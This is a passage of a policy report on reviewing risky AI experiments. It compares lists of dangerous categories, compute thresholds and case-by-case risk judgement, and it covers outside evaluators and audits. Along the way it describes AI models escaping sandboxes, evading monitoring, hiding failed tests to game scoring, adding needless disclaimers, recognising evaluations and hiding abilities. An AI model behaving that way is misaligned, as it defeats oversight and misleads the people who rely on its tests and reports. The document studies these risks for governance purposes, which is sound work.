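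Such a team could check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The article accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An evaluator with access to schedules and computing records could establish the dates and examine how staff used each new model during the 14 days.

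Evaluators would have less effect on the decision itself, because under Amodei's plan they would verify and report but have no power to veto a run. Their reports could still make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, if the evaluators can publish them or send them to a regulator. A company that chooses the evaluators and can end their access would keep considerable influence over them.

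It is unclear which evaluators, if any, had begun work with employee-like access by early December 2026. After Amodei's November essay, thezvi wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a real problem because the training methods an evaluator most needs to see are also the ones competitors would most like to copy.

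Outside reviewers have already done more limited work. OpenAI found that it had accidentally exposed models' step-by-step reasoning to automated graders in some RL training, and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the company's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with its analysis. In August, Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. Such reviews can expose weak reasoning, but the company has usually chosen the question and finished the experiment before the review begins.

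## Can the dangerous kinds of AI experiment be listed?

AI companies now decide for themselves which of their experiments are risky. A list would take part of that decision away from them.

### The case for a list

Checking an experiment against a list can be quick. A team already knows whether it plans to train a model on a restricted virus dataset, and doesn't have to forecast what the model will learn. Two companies with the same plan should also get the same answer, so neither gains an advantage by having a more relaxed committee.

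A list also makes it harder for a laboratory to clear its own work. Under a risk criterion, a team that wants to go ahead can decide that its sandbox is secure, and a regulator would struggle to prove that this judgement was dishonest. To avoid review under a list, the team would have to misstate a fact, such as which data it used or what behaviour it rewarded, and an inspector can check those facts months later in the training code and logs.

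Computing power is probably the easiest thing to list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours it as a trigger because the risk of a catastrophic AI failure is hard to assess, while developers can count operations and regulators can step in early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests requiring a risk assessment before any training run above a computing threshold. It expects the burden to be small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

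With a list, regulators might also need fewer experts. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) points out that inspectors need less technical expertise when they work from a checklist. This matters for AI because governments have struggled to hire specialists.

### What happened under the Select Agent Program

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses American laboratories to work with listed microbes and toxins, to see what AI regulators could learn from it. The program covers both research and finished products, and it applies to private laboratories as well as those with federal grants.

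Officials in the program have stopped some work, suspending or revoking 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016. About 300 organisations were registered in 2016. The program also lists three kinds of restricted experiment that need special approval. Two resemble NIH's categories for drug resistance and potent toxins. Officials added the third, which covers combining the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, after COVID-19 appeared.

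From 2014 to 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might be restricted. Only 20 met the definition, and officials refused eight of those because they could have made a disease harder to control in people. The list led laboratories to bring these experiments to the regulator, but officials still had to judge the possible harm. Laboratories may have submitted the other 93 requests because even a short list leaves them unsure what it covers, or because they prefer to ask when they face penalties for a mistake.

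Anderson-Samways and Acharya take the refusals as evidence that the program reduced risk. That is reasonable, although nobody can know whether any of the eight experiments would have caused an outbreak. They base their wider judgement that the program works partly on interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run it.

The program also had clear failures. An Army laboratory at Dugway shipped anthrax even though its own tests had shown that the concentration was still above the permitted limit. Even a list with numerical limits, then, doesn't stop a laboratory from wrongly clearing itself unless someone else verifies the facts. Laboratories that know both the checklist and the inspection date can also tidy up beforehand. In a survey of about 2,250 violations, inspectors had discovered more high-risk ones when they arrived unannounced.

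Even the names of microbes can be ambiguous, because biologists don't always agree on where one species ends and another begins. By 2016, this kind of confusion had led to the destruction of microbial collections in 13 documented cases.

The list names microbes already known to be dangerous but mostly leaves out those that someone could make dangerous, which is its largest gap. Several official reviews proposed relying more on risk assessment, or at least exploring the idea, but little changed. According to one interviewee, CDC officials worried about liability. If an accident happens under a checklist, they can say the laboratory should have followed it, but if they assessed the risk themselves, they may share the blame.

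Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that lists suit known hazards with known controls, and that AI rules also need some judgement of risk. They suggest keeping some checklists secret so that companies can't prepare for them. Secrecy could work for the questions in a model evaluation, but not for a list that triggers review, because researchers won't know to report an experiment if they can't see the list.

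### Biology's seven categories, rewritten for AI

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) tried to adapt biology's list of dual-use research of concern to generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. They rewrote each of the list's seven categories.

| Biological category | Version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Language models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, and strengthen cyberattacks |
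| Disrupts immunity or vaccines | Models outpace watermarks and fact-checking, and can put errors into code, legal texts or medical statements that are hard to spot |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave unpredictably or undetectably, and developers release them without enough protection against copying and attack |
| Spreads more easily | Models can disguise malicious code or language, and produce text faster than people can control |
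| Infects new hosts | Models are cheap to reproduce and use, so more people can misuse them |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People come to depend on AI, and trust in information erodes |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that cause new harms, and can automate attacks such as phishing |

Suppose a reviewer receives two plans, one to fine-tune a language model to summarise hospital notes and the other to train the same model to write phishing emails that get past spam filters. The reviewer should clear the hospital project quickly and examine the phishing project closely. But the statements in the right-hand column apply to both, because they describe what language models can do and how society uses them rather than what either team is planning.

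Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that the categories cover research on language models in general. They don't want to prohibit this research, and they think the label has political value because it would show that governments take the technology seriously. They also concede that oversight of dual-use research works mainly through government grants, which the large AI developers don't depend on.

A trigger that covers the whole field doesn't help a national reviewer choose which experiments to look at. The categories are more useful when they describe the experiment itself. For example, the entry on evading detection could cover "training a model so that a named detector finds its harmful output less often", which would include the phishing team's experiment but not the hospital team's.

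Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, got closer to a usable list by covering only biology. They paired each kind of dangerous laboratory work with something an AI model might do. One example, designing viral variants that escape immunity, was the only one that researchers had fully demonstrated. They reject lists of named pathogens for AI evaluations because such lists are easy to follow but can make people less alert to new dangers. Their own table is still a list, but of abilities rather than microbes. They wrote it to guide tests before a model is deployed, so a reviewer who used it before training would have to predict the model's abilities.

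### Four ways to write an entry

An entry can define an experiment by its subject, method, input or intended result. The example entries below don't come from any law or proposal.

| Basis | Illustrative entry | Harmless experiment it covers | Hazardous experiment it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Training a model on tasks in offensive computer security | A university trains a small model to explain long-repaired software flaws to students | A general coding run in which the model learns to break out of its sandbox |
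| Method | Letting AI systems change the training of a successor model without a person approving each change | An agent tries 50 settings overnight for a small weather model | The same process on a frontier model, with a person who approves every change unread |
| Input | Training on data from a restricted register | A team trains a model to find faulty measurements, and keeps it inside the secure system that holds the data | Fine-tuning an open genome model on public sequences from viruses that infect humans |
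| Intended result | Training a model to deceive its overseers | A safety team trains a toy model to lie about the colour of a card, to test a lie detector | A coding run whose scoring accidentally rewards the model for hiding failed tests |

List entries based on subject are easy to read, but they suit specialised models better than general ones. A frontier model may learn about computer security from ordinary programming tasks that nobody would classify as security work.

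The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines restricted research largely by method. Its list includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could take place outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. But the entry on training methods applies only if they "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed. A researcher whose method needs 30% less computing power wouldn't know whether to report it.

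List entries that name a research method can cover work that a computing threshold would miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each required the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher considers that amount of hardware small enough to be effectively undetectable. A regulator could therefore list such research and still have no way of knowing when someone ignores the listing.

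In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose combining two of these approaches for biological AI models. A model would go to review before training if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous ability, or if they planned to train it on data in any of the top four Biosecurity Data Levels. The data trigger requires less judgement from the developer. The expected-ability trigger can also work fairly well in biology, because teams often build a model for one purpose. EVEScape's developers, for instance, set out to predict which viral mutations would evade immunity.

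Hanke and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose AI, where dangerous abilities emerge without anyone intending them. The excessive disclaimers that Mythos Preview learned were also unintended, so a list entry based on intended results would not have covered that run.

### How computing thresholds age

Even a precise list can go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. The Act places extra duties on developers of models that it classes as posing a systemic risk.

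More models pass a fixed threshold as developers buy more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for 10^26 operations was 81. The exact numbers are uncertain because the forecast extrapolates from data that ends in 2023. But if it is roughly right, a threshold meant for a few frontier developers will cover a much larger group, and the burden will no longer be small.

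Developers need less computing power over time to reach a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation based on computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and drop below the EU's threshold early in the third.

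Regulators then need a higher threshold to keep the number of cases manageable and a lower one to keep covering the same dangerous ability, so no single number can do both.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), developers can also stay below a threshold by reusing existing models or by giving a trained model more computing power when it runs, which no existing threshold counts. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computer clusters and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. Better methods for training across many small clusters would undermine the first condition. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to scale may eventually let developers with far less money and computing power come close to the frontier.

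A US executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 operations. Developers had passed that figure by the time Pannu and colleagues wrote about it, and the government revoked the order in January 2025. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, falls well below the EU's general threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it under the Act's other criteria. That would close the gap for only one model, and it would depend on officials' judgement.

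The usual remedy is to revise the list on a schedule. The select agent rules require a review every two years, according to *Pathogen Security*, and the European Commission can update its computing threshold without full parliamentary approval. Two years would be slow for AI. In the example above, the computing power needed would fall to a ninth of its original level between reviews.

Revising the list more often makes planning harder. A company could start a run that takes months and find halfway through that it needs approval. Exempting runs already under way would solve that problem, but it might also exempt the run that prompted the revision. Those who control the list may also disagree about how to revise it. Under the institute's draft treaty, a technical body could revise the categories, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

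The same draft proposes a very different remedy, a list of permitted training techniques. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on the list, so a new method would be banned until officials approved it. An out-of-date list would then block new work instead of letting it through. The drawback is that people with harmless ideas would have to wait for officials to understand those ideas.

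### Splitting and relabelling experiments

Suppose any training run above 10^25 operations needs approval, and a company wants to do one of 3 × 10^25. It could avoid this by splitting it into four runs of 7.5 × 10^24, each starting from the model the last one produced. Counting all the training a model has ever had prevents this, and both the EU's threshold and the FRONTIER Act use cumulative totals. But a cumulative total measures the model's history instead of the new experiment, so once a model is over the threshold, even five minutes of harmless fine-tuning would need approval.

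Other kinds of entry are easier to evade by splitting up the work. A company that wants a model to break into networks could train it to find software flaws in one project, write test programs in another and manage remote computers in a third. None of the three plans would have to mention an attack. Biology has a similar problem. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the select agent rules cover only whole genomes, not shorter sequences that might still be dangerous.

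A rule could count related experiments as one, for instance if they start from the same model and develop related abilities within a year. The company would have to record where every model came from, and someone would have to decide which abilities are related. That decision brings back some of the judgement a list was meant to avoid. At a large company, hundreds of projects may start from the same model, so a broad rule could send all of them to national review. A company could avoid a narrow rule by waiting 13 months between experiments or switching to another model.

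Adding up work across organisations is harder still, since a regulator would need confidential plans from each. The draft treaty covers the case of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. It would make each government responsible for the part within its borders.

Relabelling is a simpler trick, because a team only has to call its attack training "code quality". Scher proposes that organisations get signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is active or planned. Persuading five people to lie is harder than persuading one, although staff outside the team may not know what the project does. An AI system could also screen a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to check that the system saw all the relevant code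 and that nobody had tricked it.

### When the list catches defensive research

People who study dangers to defend against them often run the kinds of experiment a list describes. To test whether the company's monitoring would detect deception, a safety team might train a model to deceive its overseers. A list entry on deceptive models would cover that experiment but would probably miss a commercial training run that produces deception by accident.

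The Select Agent Program illustrates some of the drawbacks. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers who worked with select agents thought the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on required security upgrades. A senior laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers faced a year's wait for registration. But a literature review they cite found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back innovation. A year's delay would do more damage in AI, because the company might replace the model before the safety team could test it.

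Exempting defensive work would be a weak remedy, because a model trained to attack networks has the same abilities whether its developers meant to test a defence or break into a bank. If the exemption depends on purpose, applicants will learn to describe their purpose as defensive. Anthropic's exemption for safety work during its 14-day wait has the same weakness.

An exemption could instead depend on conditions that an inspector can check, such as a small model, no internet access and a fixed date for deleting the weights. Such conditions would be much harder to abuse, and they would let the team with the toy model start at once. They would not help a team that needs to study deception in the company's most capable model, because a small model may behave differently.

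## Can reviewers judge the risk of an AI experiment in advance?

Precautions such as a sealed network make experiments on almost any topic safer. Lists of risky categories mostly leave these precautions out, but a reviewer applying a risk criterion can consider them first.

### The case for judging risk

Suppose two teams test whether the same unreleased model, with its refusals switched off, can break into a practice network. The first team runs ten copies for an afternoon on machines with no outside connection, and an engineer watches. The second runs a thousand copies over a weekend on machines that can download software from the internet. If hacking tests were a listed category, both teams would go to national review. A reviewer who judged the risk instead could clear the first experiment in a day and spend the time saved on the second. The second team would also have a reason to copy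 the first team's precautions, since that might spare it national review.

A risk criterion can also cover work that nobody thought to list. In 2018 a student team in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, tried to make a fungus kill more cockroaches by helping it escape their immune defences. The same methods might strengthen other pathogens. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, note that US policy would not have required a dual-use review, because the project involved none of the listed agents, toxins or outcomes. The competition's organisers consider the project a near miss and added rules on gain-of-function projects in 2019.

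A similar case in AI is an ordinary coding run whose scoring accidentally rewards the model for hiding failed tests. A reviewer might not foresee that fault either, but one who asks what the model could do if the scoring went wrong will at least check the sandbox.

### What a reviewer could score

The judgement is easier to discuss and check if reviewers split it into parts. The answers in this table are illustrative.

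| Component | Lower risk | Higher risk | How a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's capability | Fails beginners' hacking exercises | Already finds unknown flaws in real software | Test the starting model, then forecast what training will add |
| Tools and networks | Produces text only | Runs code with live internet access | Read the configuration |
| Safeguards switched off | None | Refusals and monitoring | Read the configuration |
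| Containment | A sandbox that skilled testers recently failed to break | A new sandbox that nobody has attacked | Attack it, though unknown flaws may remain |
| Scale | One copy for an hour | Thousands of copies for weeks | Read the plan |
| Reversibility | The team can delete the model and restore every machine | Thieves could copy the weights, or the model could damage outside systems | Judgement |
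| What the results would reveal | Confirmation of a published finding | A method that others could use to build a hacking model | Judgement |

The components depend on one another, so adding up the scores can mislead. Suppose reviewers score each one from 0 to 3. A frontier model with internet access and a weak sandbox gets 3 each for capability, tools and containment. If it gets 0 for everything else, its total is 9. A more ordinary experiment that gets 2 on five components totals 10 and ranks as riskier. A better rule would refer any experiment that combines a strong model with weak containment, whatever its other scores.

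Containment also doesn't reduce the last component. If others could learn from the results how to build a hacking model, publishing them creates a danger even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

### Why expected harm is unstable

Expected harm is easy to calculate as probability times severity, but for rare disasters nobody knows the probability.

Suppose an escape from a training run would cause $10 billion of damage, and any experiment with an expected harm above $1 million goes to national review. Two reviewers could reasonably guess that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, respectively. The first would calculate an expected harm of $10 million and refer the case, while the second would calculate $100,000 and clear it.

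Reviewers would learn the escape rate from experience only slowly. If 300 similar runs ended without an escape, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. (At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs, and by then the company would be training a different model.

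Reviewers can instead break the probability into steps. For serious damage to follow, the model has to try to escape, the sandbox has to fail, the monitoring has to miss the escape, and the model has to harm an outside system. If each step has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of serious damage is 1 in 10,000. If the chance at each step is really 30%, the result is about 1 in 120, which is 81 times as high. The steps are also linked, because a model that can get out of the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitoring. An estimate made for the average model would then be too low.

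The US biology policy avoids the arithmetic with its phrase "non-trivial likelihood", but the reviewer still has to estimate the likelihood.

Greene and colleagues describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the risk from reactors. It picks a level of risk so low that virtually everyone should accept it, then requires whatever precautions bring the risk below that level. They suggest that a similar common level could help with dual-use biology, though they concede that misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident.

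They also point out that reviewers need not agree on the size of a risk if the precaution is easy. Disconnecting a training machine from the internet might take an engineer a few hours. That is worth doing whether the expected harm is $10 million or $100,000, so the two reviewers could impose the same condition without settling their disagreement.

### Quick questions first

Reviewers can't analyse every experiment this closely. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative developed with outside experts for research funders, sets out a way to spend most of the effort on a few cases. Funders first judge the scientific merit of the proposals and then screen the shortlisted ones for danger. The rapid screen asks whether a laboratory project involves:

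- a pathogen of known epidemic or pandemic risk;
- changes to a biological agent that could make it cause large-scale harm;
- an agent whose potential for large-scale harm is unknown.

If all three answers are no, the project needs only the funder's ordinary checks. If any answer is yes, the funder does a detailed assessment, asking separately how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. To judge likelihood, the funder considers the planned procedures, the facility, the expertise of the safety staff and the institution's track record. The funder also asks whether safer research could produce the same information or health benefit. If the project still looks worthwhile, the third step is to agree on precautions. The researchers need a plan to pause and tell the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous.

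The third screening question matters most for novel work. Under the NIH Guidelines, an experiment that fits no other class can start when the researcher notifies the committee. NTI instead treats an unknown level of danger as a reason to review the experiment more closely.

The guidance doesn't yet provide a screen for purely computational projects, but reviewers of AI experiments could use the same structure. They might ask whether the experiment uses one of the company's most capable models, whether the model could reach anything outside its sandbox, and whether the experiment involves a kind of training the company hasn't tried before. The full assessment, perhaps with a safety case, would follow only if reviewers found a reason for concern during the screen.

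Suppose a company plans 1,000 experiments, of which 10 are hazardous. A half-hour screen flags 9 of the hazardous ones and a tenth of the others, or 108 in all. If a full assessment takes 40 hours, the company spends about 4,800 hours on review, instead of the 40,000 it would take to assess every experiment fully. But the screen misses one hazardous experiment, which goes ahead without further review. It is therefore better for the screen to flag too many experiments than too few.

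### Warning signs before a threshold

A developer usually learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, by testing it, and the risky training may already be finished by then.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes watching for the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, arranges these skills in zones that lead from basic abilities towards a "red line" of unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government AI institutes about each skill when they first identify it, and the institutes would warn one another.

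Testing a model for the separate skills that a dangerous act requires could help a reviewer judge a training run before it starts. To escape from a sandbox unaided, a model might need to notice that it is in one, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and keep working on the outside. If tests show that the starting model can already do the first three, a run that rewards long independent work could add the fourth, so it deserves closer review than the same run on a model that can do none of them. The reviewer could then rely partly on measurements and would have less to forecast.

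Testing for precursor skills works only if the dangerous ability requires them. A model might escape by persuading an employee to open a connection, without finding any flaw in the software. In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether researchers can break dangerous capabilities into parts and track each one separately. It generally preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors. Using both would be sensible, because precursor tests give earlier warning and direct tests show whether a model has gained the ability without the expected skills.

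### Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research is especially hard to review because the danger may come from hundreds of small improvements rather than a single experiment. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) then tried to work out what pacing should mean.

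Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a company crossed one, officials would consider how to move its researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work, defences for society or wider use of existing AI. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs.

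IFP gives several examples of what a threshold might measure, though it doesn't propose any of them:

- how fast capabilities improve from one model to the next;
- whether an AI system has found an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption;
- whether someone has used an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment;
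- how much harm misaligned AI systems have caused over a period.

The encryption and weapon thresholds are fairly clear, but by the time a company crosses either, the dangerous method already exists. The speed of improvement could give earlier warning. However, IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A company could therefore cross a speed threshold on one measure but not the other.

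Even so, thresholds have an advantage when people disagree about the future. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, found experts divided on how likely AI research is to become highly automated and speed up dramatically. Someone who thinks this will never happen can accept a strict rule that applies only if it does, since they expect it never to apply.

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) argues that companies should start measuring early warning signs now. If the signs appear, he argues, a company should pause development unless it already has the protective measures in place.

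For now, companies apply such thresholds to themselves. Google DeepMind has one for automating AI research and another for accelerating it, and the model card for its Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch (2026).

### How often do expert reviewers agree?

The best evidence comes from biology. In 2021, Greene and colleagues asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four iGEM projects each, using a form based on the US government's dual-use guide. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project.

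The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did. For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The reviewers also chose which of eight precautions to endorse, ranging from more training to stopping the project. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of these choices. Random choices would produce about 58% agreement, given that the experts endorsed an average of 2.43 precautions.

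One project would have used insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria. Two of the eight experts wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts felt the same way, a randomly chosen panel of five would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including none of them. Whether anyone argued for stopping the project could then depend on who was on the panel.

The reviewers gave the cockroach fungus, the near miss, the lowest average rating of the four, without knowing how the organisers had judged it. They may have been right to worry less, but the result means a confident panel could clear a project that alarms people with more experience of the case.

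The study probably exaggerates how much real committees disagree. The reviewers worked alone, couldn't question the teams, and saw borderline projects chosen because they had raised concern. They would have agreed more about obviously safe or dangerous projects, but committees most need a risk criterion for borderline ones. University ethics boards, which do meet and discuss, have also reached very different decisions in studies cited by Prunkl and colleagues.

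In other fields, how well reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* compared two reviews of each of 46 AI papers under written guidelines. Agreement was 0.97 on the papers' implementation and 0.91 on their data, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* had pairs of assessors check medical trials against a structured list. They disagreed in 5% of cases about retractions, in 37% about trial registration, and in 49% about whether the results were plausible. The figure for registration shows that even a question that sounds factual can divide reviewers. Some of the disagreement over plausibility came from differences in experience, since beginners more often left the question open where experts saw no concern.

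Neither study was about dangerous research, so their findings are only a rough guide to AI experiments. Two reviewers who read the same configuration and plan should be able to agree on whether a model has internet access, how many copies will run and which safeguards are off. They are more likely to disagree about whether the sandbox will hold and how much the results would help an attacker. A committee should therefore settle the facts first and use its meeting to discuss these judgments. Greene and colleagues recommend that members form their views in private and share them before any discussion, so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone.

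### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

A risk score also depends on what the model will be able to do after training. According to Open Philanthropy, evaluators could test what models do now but struggled to predict what they would do in the future.

Small differences in a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by Open Philanthropy, machine-learning experts gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2048. For all occupations, the date was 2120. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 72-year gap is hard to justify.

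Extrapolating a trend is more disciplined, but the result still depends on the trend chosen. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of software task that AI models can complete. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Over a year, tasks would become about 3.3 times as long at the first rate and 8 times as long at the second. A reviewer who used the slower trend could approve a year of experiments in a sandbox that was adequate for only the first few months.

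Predicting the results of a single run should be easier than predicting the progress of the whole field, because the team can measure the starting model and the run may last only weeks. Developers could check their accuracy by recording their predictions before each run and comparing them with the results. A reviewer would then know whether a team that predicts "no new hacking skills" has usually been right.

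### When models recognise a test

Testing the starting model has its own weakness, because the model may recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

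This shows that models can spot tests when asked to look for them, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then behave differently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a limitation of a related method, in which researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. The signals mostly responded to the tidy format of standard benchmarks and didn't carry over to free-form prompts.

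It is also not very reassuring when a model doesn't say that it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of answers to test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about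 being tested have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and changing behaviour, although it examined behaviour in depth in only one model.

A test could understate or overstate a model's risk if the model detects it. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may try to pass it, or may comply with harmful requests more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake. Heidari and colleagues report that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

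A reviewer can reduce this problem by assuming that the model will try to escape. In the four-step chain above, that raises the first probability from 10% to 100% and the overall chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimate then no longer depends on how the model behaved in tests, and the reviewer can concentrate on the sandbox and the monitoring, which engineers can attack and repair. The reviewer would still need to guard against a model that hides its abilities, for example by having skilled people attack the sandbox as well.

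### Vague criteria and possible remedies

A vague criterion makes it easy for a company to clear its own work. It can also scare cautious researchers off useful experiments, as some scientists fear the US biology policy will.

The usual remedy for disagreement among reviewers is a written scoring guide, such as RAND's recent criteria for biology. Guides should help most when they replace a judgement with a question that has a definite answer, such as whether anyone has attacked the sandbox in the past month. They may not help much on harder questions. Greene and colleagues gave their reviewers a detailed form and still found wide disagreement, and the students' average ratings barely changed after they worked through it. Greene and colleagues recommend requiring reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how. If one reviewer is worried about a sandbox failure and another about publication,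 the committee can then at least discuss the two dangers separately.

Precedents can make decisions more consistent, because reviewers can see how an earlier committee treated a similar run and what happened afterwards. When reviewers keep giving the same answer, it can become a rule. More than 80% of reviews of one iGEM project, which engineered bacteria to make the drug psilocybin, called for better security. Greene and colleagues suggest making such measures the default for work on psychoactive compounds. Over time, a system based on risk criteria would build up something like a list of categories. In AI, these precedents would need expiry dates, because a sandbox that contained last year's model may fail to contain a newer one.

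Neither remedy stops a company from filling in the form dishonestly. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to audit experiments that its staff cleared, ideally without seeing the original scores. Suppose auditors re-examine 100 of these experiments, chosen at random, and find 5 that should have gone to national review. The true share is then probably between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to show whether the company is roughly reliable or badly wrong. If the auditors also score some cases that the company referred, they can estimate how many harmless experiments it refers out of caution.

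Audits can't find experiments that researchers never proposed. To keep researchers from abandoning useful work, a regulator could give binding answers about planned experiments within a fixed time, and promise not to punish anyone who described their plan honestly and followed the answer.

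## How would each rule sort the same AI experiments?

Lists and risk criteria sort many experiments the same way, so the cases where the results differ matter most for choosing between them. Three simplified rules, none taken from a law or a proposal, are enough to find some of these cases.

The short list sends an experiment to national review if it involves:

- testing how well a frontier model can attack computer systems;
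- training a model to deceive its overseers;
- letting AI systems change a successor model's training without a person approving each change;
- training a biology model on restricted virus data.

Under the risk criterion, the institution's reviewers refer an experiment if they see a realistic chance of serious harm outside the organisation, even with its precautions in place.

The hybrid rule starts with a safe list, which exempts studies of public models that involve no further training. The list also exempts training a small language model on a machine with no internet connection, if the team sets a date for deleting the model. Any other experiment on the short list goes straight to national review, and the institution's reviewers apply the risk criterion to the rest.

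| Experiment | Short list | Risk criterion | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study of a small public model | Clear | Clear | Exempt |
| Training a small model to deceive, to study detection | National review | Clear | Exempt |
| Cyber evaluation of an unreleased model with its refusals off | National review | Depends on the sandbox | National review |
| Large RL run with tool use | Clear | National review | National review |
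| Largely automated loop that develops a successor model | National review, unless a person formally approves each change | Probably national review | National review in most cases |
| Fine-tuning a biology model on sensitive virus data | National review | Probably national review | National review |

### Why the verdicts differ

Interpretability researchers look inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Suppose a student traces how a small model stores the names of capital cities. Anyone can already download the model, it has no tools, and the findings would be of little use to an attacker. All three rules let the student start immediately.

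The short list sorts the deception study poorly, because the study matches the list's description even though the model is too weak to be dangerous and the team will delete it.

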